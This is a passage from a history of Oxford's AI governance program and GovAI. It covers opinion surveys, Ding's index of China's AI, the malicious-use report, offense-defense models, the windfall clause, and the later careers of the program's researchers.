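Zhang and Dafoe also studied public opinion because they expected the public to gain influence over AI policy. For the Center for the Governance of AI, they had the polling firm YouGov survey Americans in June 2018, and they published the results in January 2019. YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and matched them to a sample of 2,000 by age, gender, race, education and other traits (Campus Technology, *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?*, 2019).

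The best-known result is that 82 per cent of respondents agreed that AI, robots or both need careful management. Zhang and Dafoe adapted this statement from a European Union poll to compare the two publics, and the figures were similar. But the statement is easy to agree with because it doesn't mention any trade-offs or specify who should do the managing.

Americans wanted AI to be managed but had relatively little confidence in the governments that would normally do it. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop and manage AI in the public interest, and 49 per cent had as much in the US military. Technology companies other than Facebook came next, along with scientific organisations and intelligence agencies. The federal government, state governments and the United Nations ranked below them, and Facebook came last.

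Support for developing AI was modest, with 41 per cent in favour and 22 per cent against. It was strongest among graduates, the well paid, men and people with programming experience. Opinion was almost evenly split on high-level machine intelligence, which 12 per cent thought would be extremely bad, possibly causing human extinction.

Zhang and Dafoe's survey included an experiment relevant to the concern that talk of an AI race intensifies the race. They gave some respondents a nationalist message, some a message about AI's threat to humanity, and others information about the risks of an arms race with China. The first two made no difference to people's policy preferences. The third slightly reduced support for more military spending on AI. This is mildly reassuring about describing the dangers of a race to the public, but a single message in a questionnaire is a weak test of the effects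 of years of political rhetoric, and the survey sampled adults in general rather than the people who decide on arms spending.

Zhang and Dafoe called their findings more suggestive than conclusive, but the public still wants AI to be controlled. In an October 2026 poll that Ortutay and Sanders (2026) describe in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the US government to keep AI under human control. In the same poll, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Whom to trust remains a problem, since few thought either party would handle the issue better and 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's performance on it.

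Enthusiasm for AI seems to have fallen, though pollsters have asked different questions. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), 44 per cent of Americans called AI a bad thing and 35 per cent a good one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a preference for slowing development, so Americans don't necessarily want it stopped.

### Ding's measure of China's AI

Jeffrey Ding studied China, which American politicians named most often as the rival. In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) used his own translations of Chinese documents to examine what lay behind the plan, and built an index to compare China's position with America's.

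The AI Potential Index is based on four drivers of AI development: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI sector. For each driver, Ding chose measures with reliable figures for both China and the United States and calculated each country's share of the world total. He combined these shares into a score from 0 to 100, which represents a country's share of the world's AI capabilities. China scored 17 and the United States 33. China led only in data, and Ding calculated that data would have to matter more than four times as much as each of the other drivers for the two countries to score equally.

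Ding called the index a first estimate, in which the relative sizes meant more than the exact numbers. Its measures were rough. He measured data by the number of mobile phone users, which is a poor indicator of whether a company can get useful data or train a model on it. Axios' *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018) also treated a share of world resources as a measure of quality, which the index doesn't support.

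Ding disputed four misconceptions about AI in China. He used the score to argue that China was not winning an AI arms race. He also argued that China's AI effort began before the State Council's plan. Local governments and companies were already at work, and the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier. Nor did Beijing direct everything, since ministries, private firms, universities and local governments were pursuing their own interests. Finally, Ding found that Chinese researchers and companies did discuss AI ethics and safety. For example, the research institute of the technology company Tencent had published a book calling for "strong regulations", although other Chinese AI leaders dismissed such talk.

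Ding's ranking has held up less well than his description of how China's system works. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that American and Chinese models have traded first place several times since early 2025, and that the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026. China is ahead in publications, citations and patents, while the United States still produces more top models. This doesn't prove that Ding's figures were wrong for 2018. A country's share of chips, researchers and investment is a poor guide to the quality of its best model, because one strong company can produce it. DeepSeek, whose R1 model briefly matched the best American one in February 2025, is a private firm, which fits Ding's description of a system with many independent organisations.

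Ding has since shifted his focus from who invents the best technology to how well a country spreads it through its economy. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he argues that this spread matters more for a general-purpose technology. He still finds China well behind by this measure, citing its slow adoption of earlier digital technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills.

### Malicious use and the case for publishing

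In February 2017 Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired a two-day workshop in Oxford on how criminals, terrorists and hostile states might use AI. The resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), had 26 authors, including Dafoe, Garfinkel and Flynn. Most came from outside Oxford, including from OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for a New American Security.

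Brundage and his co-authors looked about five years ahead and expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, make new ones possible, and make attacks more precise and harder to trace. They sorted the dangers into three domains. In digital security, software could write convincing fraudulent emails to thousands of people, each tailored to its target. In physical security, attackers could use drones or tamper with self-driving cars. In political security, governments could analyse surveillance data in bulk, and propagandists could produce fake videos and personalised messages.

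"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that researchers consider how others might misuse their work and warn those at risk. It also recommended borrowing methods from computer security and bringing more kinds of people into the discussion. Its most contentious suggestion was to consider limits on openness, such as assessing the risks of a paper before publishing it. The report contains scenarios and expert judgement but no estimates of how likely each attack was, and its authors disagreed on several points.

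The digital forecast now looks sound, at least about what AI can do. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, the computer scientist Dawn Song wrote that frontier AI agents can find and exploit real software vulnerabilities.

The suggestion about openness conflicted with a common view in computer security. When someone finds a flaw in a program, publishing it often helps defenders, because it pressures the maker to fix the flaw and users can then install the fix. When OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, some critics objected by analogy with publishing software flaws.

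Toby Shevlane and Dafoe examined the analogy in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They argued that publication helps both attackers and defenders, so the outcome depends on who gains more. Attackers gain little if they already have the knowledge, would soon have found it themselves, or lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain a lot if they will work on a solution, a good one exists, and it can reach everyone who needs it.

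Software flaws usually do well on the last two points, since a programmer can write a patch once and send it to millions of machines. Many harmful uses of AI exploit people and institutions instead. If a system writes persuasive fake news, no update will make all readers harder to fool, and changing how newspapers, courts or elections check evidence is slow and expensive. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that AI researchers can't assume publication favours defence just because it often does for software. They offered a framework but didn't measure the balance in any particular case. Publication also has other benefits, such as faster science, that may justify it even when it helps attackers somewhat.

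### When more investment helps the attacker

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides invest more. Earlier scholars often expressed this balance as a fixed ratio, such as 3:1 if an attacker needed $3 million to defeat a defender who had spent $1 million. A fixed ratio implies that $6 million would defeat $2 million, but Garfinkel and Dafoe saw no reason to assume so. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because an army can walk round it, but a wall twice as long may stop the army altogether. In their models of ground invasions and some cyberattacks, growing investment on both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

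The cyberattack model concerns zero days, flaws in a program that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. If the program has N flaws, and A and D are the efforts that attacker and defender put into finding them, the attacker can expect to hold this many zero days:

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share the defender has missed. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average.

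As a simplified example, suppose a program has 10 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker finds a particular flaw that the defender misses with probability p(1 − p), so the attacker holds at least one zero day with probability 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance of at least one zero day | Expected number of zero days |
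|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

When both sides search a little, they tend to find different flaws, which gives the attacker an advantage, but when both search almost exhaustively, the defender finds nearly everything. The illustration agrees with the paper's model, in which equal efforts of 10p give 10p(1 − p) expected zero days. This number peaks at 2.5, when each side finds half the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe count the expected number of zero days, while the middle column gives the chance of having any.

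That difference matters for an attacker who needs only one way in. With 1,000 flaws instead of 10, a defender who finds 99 per cent of them still leaves an equally capable attacker about ten zero days on average, and almost certainly at least one. The defender eventually wins in this model too, but only by finding almost every flaw.

The result depends mainly on the assumptions that the number of flaws is finite, that nobody adds new ones during the search, and that a flaw becomes harmless once the defender finds it. In practice, companies keep releasing new code, and users can be slow to install patches. If new flaws appear as fast as defenders remove old ones, the later phase may never arrive. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern still holds if each extra unit of effort finds fewer flaws, or if the two sides tend to find the same ones, which helps the defender. It also holds when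 the two sides have unequal budgets, as long as the defender's keeps growing.

Missile defence shows what happens when the defender can't cover every gap. Suppose each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of stopping its target, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. If the attacker fires 10 missiles and the ship fires 10 interceptors, one missile hits on average. With 100 on each side, an average of ten hit. More investment by both sides keeps favouring the attacker, because the defender can't fill the sky with interceptors without their getting in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought defensive drones might eventually be able to block every gap against other drones, since drones can hover and coordinate, but the researchers were far from certain.

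They expected AI tools that search for software flaws to have an ambiguous effect in the short term. Better tools have the same effect as more effort by both sides, which helps attackers when effort is low, but the tools may also find the same flaws for everyone, which helps defenders. In the long run, they expected defence to win if the tools could find most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. The agents Song described show that the tools have become powerful, but whether defenders are close to that point depends on how many flaws remain and how quickly people fix them.

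## How far did the program shape companies, governments and later research?

The program's best-known attempt to change what AI companies do was the windfall clause, a binding promise by a company to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. *Windfall Clause*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Bostrom with the idea. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues developed it into a full proposal in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). They thought such profits were unlikely, but feared that mass unemployment and extreme inequality might come with them.

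### How the clause would work

A company would sign a contract with an organisation that would later distribute the money. Its payments would depend on its yearly profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The rates would rise in steps, as with income tax. Purely as an illustration, O'Keefe and colleagues suggested no payment on profits up to 0.1 per cent of gross world product, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent on those between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that.

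A company with profits of 2 per cent of gross world product would pay as follows:

| Part of the profits (share of gross world product) | Rate | Payment (share of gross world product) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% |
| 1% to 2% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Total | | 0.209% |

The total is about 10 per cent of the company's profits. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20 per cent rate. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 per cent of gross world product, so it would have owed nothing. Only Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the 1 per cent rate.

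### Objections to the clause

Directors of an American company must act in its interests, so shareholders might sue a board that had promised to give away a tenth of the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the board signed it. They focused on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Judges there usually defer to managers about gifts if the amount is reasonable, and they use the tax code's limit on deductible donations, 10 per cent of a company's taxable income, as a guide. A large payment might exceed that limit, but the promise's expected cost would be much lower because the company was unlikely to have to pay.

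To estimate the clause's cost, O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. Under the clause, it would owe about $488 billion a year. After discounting future payments by 10 per cent a year and multiplying by the 1 per cent chance, they got an expected cost of about $649 million in 2019. They compared this with the $414 million, adjusted for inflation, that the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The comparison makes the clause look too expensive, because it sets the value of all future payments against a single year's giving.

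However, the figure is low only because the windfall is unlikely and far away. If the same payments began after ten years instead of 41, and the chance of owing them were 10 per cent, the same method would give about $170 billion. A board would find that sum much harder to defend as a reasonable gift. O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw this problem and wrote that "the clock is ticking", because a company with a clear prospect of a windfall would have less reason to sign.

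They also expected companies to look for ways to avoid paying. A company might move profits to a subsidiary, so they proposed counting the profits of the whole group. It might pay the money to shareholders first, but the law restricts dividends when a company has debts to meet. It might sell its AI to a company that hadn't signed, but the sale price would count as profit.

These answers depend on courts still being able to enforce a contract against one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested requiring the company to pay the other side's legal fees and to give the other side access to any AI that might help the company win in court, but they admitted that no contract could fully solve the problem. According to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, differences between English and Delaware law could also make a windfall clause hard to enforce in the United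 Kingdom.

Investors might also prefer companies that hadn't signed, which would put the more public-spirited ones at a disadvantage. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested paying in shares, so that a company could still offer new investors a prior claim on its profits. They wrote that the project might not be worth pursuing if bad incentives proved unavoidable.

*The Windfall Clause* accepted that taxes have more democratic legitimacy than the clause, and supported replacing the clause with a well-designed global tax if one ever came about. But a national tax would mostly benefit the country where the company was based, while the clause could pay people anywhere.

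The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* makes the more basic objection that the clause takes effect only after AI has already concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that the clause would share the profits of advanced AI but leave control of it in private hands. They were "not very confident that, all things considered, it ought to be adopted".

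### Pledges by AI companies

No company appears to have signed a windfall clause by December 2026. OpenAI had a related arrangement, a cap on its first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment, before O'Keefe and colleagues published their report. They cited the cap as a precedent, so it is poor evidence of their influence.

More recent plans involve shares. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund if its stockholders approved, but it gave little information about whom the fund would support (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). OpenAI has discussed a scheme in which American AI companies would each give up a 5 per cent stake for public benefit. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* describes the talks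 as early and conceptual, with no sign that other companies would take part. Neither article connects either plan with the Oxford proposal.

The plans would also pay out differently. A fund with 5 per cent of the shares has a claim on the company however large or small the company is. Under the illustrative rates, the clause would cost a company less than 5 per cent of its profits until they passed about 1.3 per cent of gross world product, and more than 5 per cent after that.

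O'Keefe and colleagues had considered a public fund that would own shares in AI companies, but thought companies might accept the clause more readily because they would probably never have to pay. So far companies have offered shares and avoided the clause, possibly because enormous profits now seem less remote, which makes a promise to share them more expensive.

The Windfall Clause led to further research, including a formal model of it in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021).

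### The Shared Prosperity Initiative

GovAI wrote in its report for 2020 that the windfall project had inspired the Partnership on AI to launch its Shared Prosperity Initiative. The Partnership is a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, academics and civil society groups, and the initiative concerns AI's effects on jobs.

The Partnership on AI gives a different account. Klinova (2020) announced the initiative in June 2020 in *What's the responsibility of the AI industry*, which does not mention the clause and describes the initiative as building on the work of the Partnership's existing expert group on AI, labour and the economy. In *PAI Launches New Phase of Shared Prosperity Initiative*, Klinova credited the ideas of the steering committee's members. The initiative mainly proposed that companies set targets for their effect on the number of good jobs. Klinova said that carbon emissions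 targets had inspired this proposal at a seminar that GovAI hosted and published as *Stephanie Bell and Katya Klinova on Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity*.

The two groups knew each other's work. O'Keefe and colleagues thanked Klinova for help with their report, and Klinova's announcement quoted Anton Korinek, an economist and GovAI affiliate. The Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* later cited the windfall paper. But the clause would share the money after automation had made a company rich, while the initiative asked companies to build AI that creates good jobs. The windfall project may have been one of several influences on the initiative, a smaller role than GovAI claimed.

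### Impact statements and cooperative AI

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring every paper to include a statement about its possible effects on society. Dafoe, Anderljung, Shevlane and four other researchers wrote a guide to help authors do this. GovAI reported that the guide had over 14,000 views, compared with about 12,000 abstracts submitted to the conference. That is a lot for such a guide, but one author may account for several views, and view counts don't measure whether anyone changed their research. After the guide, the program co-organised a workshop on the subject and co-wrote an assessment for the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

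The requirement the guide explained lasted only a year. In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a mandatory checklist that included a question about negative effects on society.

The program's work on cooperative AI has lasted longer. In "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" (2020), Dafoe and seven co-authors argued that AI researchers should study how machines can cooperate and help others to cooperate. They meant situations where everyone can gain by acting together, from driving on a motorway to arms control. The paper applied Dafoe's background in international relations to a technical field. Speakers at a NeurIPS workshop that year included the political scientist James Fearon as well as computer scientists.

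GovAI states that this research led to the creation of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a $15 million philanthropic foundation. The claim is more convincing than the one about the Shared Prosperity Initiative, because the foundation took both its name and its subject from the idea of cooperative AI. It was still operating in 2026, with a GovAI affiliate, Lewis Hammond, as research director. Oxford shares the credit with DeepMind, where six of the paper's eight authors worked. The idea was also easier to carry out than the windfall clause, because a new research field needs willing donors and researchers, while the clause needs a company to promise to give away profits.

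### The agenda and the wider field

Sandberg writes that with the program's launch and Dafoe's agenda, AI governance "had a name, a plan, and a home at FHI". GovAI makes the more modest claim that the agenda helped define and shape the field. This is easier to defend because other centres were working on similar questions.

Cambridge had two centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which dates from 2012, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, from 2016. In New York, the AI Now Institute opened in 2017 to study the social effects of AI systems already in use. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in Washington in 2019 and soon employed several people from the Oxford network, including Flynn and Zwetsloot. Dafoe and Anderljung wrote about the field's growth for a review of the year 2019, which had 50 contributors from 44 institutions.

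These centres had different priorities. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, written for AI Now, Lévesque (2026) examines whether the corporate structures of leading AI companies hold them to their promises to benefit humanity, and looks for ways to enforce those promises. O'Keefe and colleagues addressed much the same problem with the windfall clause, but they designed it as a new promise that companies could make voluntarily.

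Later researchers used some of the program's ideas. For example, Bova, Müller and Harack cited Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay on structural risk when they described the dangers of advanced AI. The program also produced teaching material, including a syllabus on AI in China by Ding and three co-authors.

*Advanced AI governance*, a later literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, maps the field in more detail than Dafoe's 2018 agenda. It divides the research into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies who could act and how, and work that recommends policies. Its definition of the field is close to Dafoe's, but its coverage of specific policies, such as licensing AI developers, pausing development, and controlling the resources needed to build AI, reflects how much the subject has changed. Dafoe had named ideal governance as the least developed part of his agenda. The reviewer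 likewise found that researchers had done more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals.

The reviewer also estimated that, on many questions, the survey captured at most about 70 per cent of the work. By then the field had grown too large for one small group to plan.

### Where the people went

There is little direct evidence that the Oxford program changed government policy. In 2020 it sent the European Commission recommendations on the EU's planned approach to AI, but the submission shows only what the group asked for. Its former staff and affiliates are a clearer link to people in power. GovAI's *Team* page gave these posts in November 2026:

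| Person | Part in the Oxford program | Post in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Founder and director | Senior director of frontier strategy and governance, Google DeepMind |
| Ben Garfinkel | Researcher | Executive director, GovAI |
| Jade Leung | Researcher and project manager | Chief technology officer, UK AI Security Institute, and AI adviser to the prime minister |
| Jeffrey Ding | Researcher on China | Assistant professor, George Washington University |
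| Baobao Zhang | Researcher on public and expert opinion | Associate professor, Syracuse University |
| Toby Shevlane | Researcher | Chief executive of Mantic, an AI forecasting company |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Lead author of the windfall report | Director of research, Institute for Law & AI |
| Helen Toner | Affiliate | Interim executive director, CSET |

Leung has worked more closely with government than anyone else in the program's network. She went to OpenAI after leaving Oxford and now holds a senior technical post at a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Several others remained in research. O'Keefe also went to OpenAI and later moved to the institute that published the newer map of the field.

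The program can't take credit for everything these prominent people did later. Many already had good academic prospects, and the program chose its staff and fellows from large numbers of applicants. Job titles also don't show which decisions a person influenced. Their careers are stronger evidence that the program found capable people early than that it changed what governments and companies did.

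### The independent GovAI

The nonprofit is now much larger than the Oxford group, which had nine core researchers. Its website listed about 60 people in November 2026, including 15 research scholars and a large operations staff. It is now an American charity with a British subsidiary and has a fellowship in Washington.

GovAI says it mainly studies the threats that general-purpose AI systems pose to security, now and in the future. Its researchers study how companies should develop and release these systems, how governments should regulate them, and how countries could cooperate. Computing power was one of many topics in Dafoe's agenda and is now a separate research area. GovAI also supports work on unemployment, inequality and privacy, and trains newcomers through fellowships and visits.

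### Influence and independence

Critics see the same careers as evidence that a small community has too much influence. Its members often shared funders, wrote papers together, and moved between research groups and the companies they studied. The windfall report's funders, for example, included both Open Philanthropy and OpenAI, and O'Keefe gave an OpenAI email address for correspondence. O'Keefe and colleagues disclosed these ties, but they also wrote that signing the clause could win a company public goodwill and reduce the risk of "adverse regulation". A reader who wants strict regulation may reasonably wonder whether researchers without such ties would have counted a lower risk of regulation as an advantage.

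The ties don't make the proposal wrong, and a company that wanted easy praise could get it more cheaply than by promising to give away half of its largest profits. The stronger concern is that a close network leaves some questions out. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote about who should benefit from advanced AI and largely set aside who should control it. They sensibly explained that control was a more complex subject for another time, but the choice also happened to suit the companies.

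Supporters reply that companies and governments make the important decisions about AI and need people who understand the risks. Dafoe had argued for this in 2020, saying that most of the value of governance research came from trained people and their relationships with decision-makers. A researcher who refuses to work with AI companies may stay independent but know little about their systems and have no say in whether the companies release them.

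The reply makes a persuasive case for some experts to work inside these organisations, but a less persuasive one that they will have influence there. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who both sit on GovAI's board, were on the OpenAI board that dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and both women left OpenAI's board.

People outside the companies also still need to check them. GovAI's current arrangements reflect both needs. Four of its affiliates, including Dafoe, work at Google DeepMind, while GovAI doesn't list any of its four board members as working for a leading AI developer.
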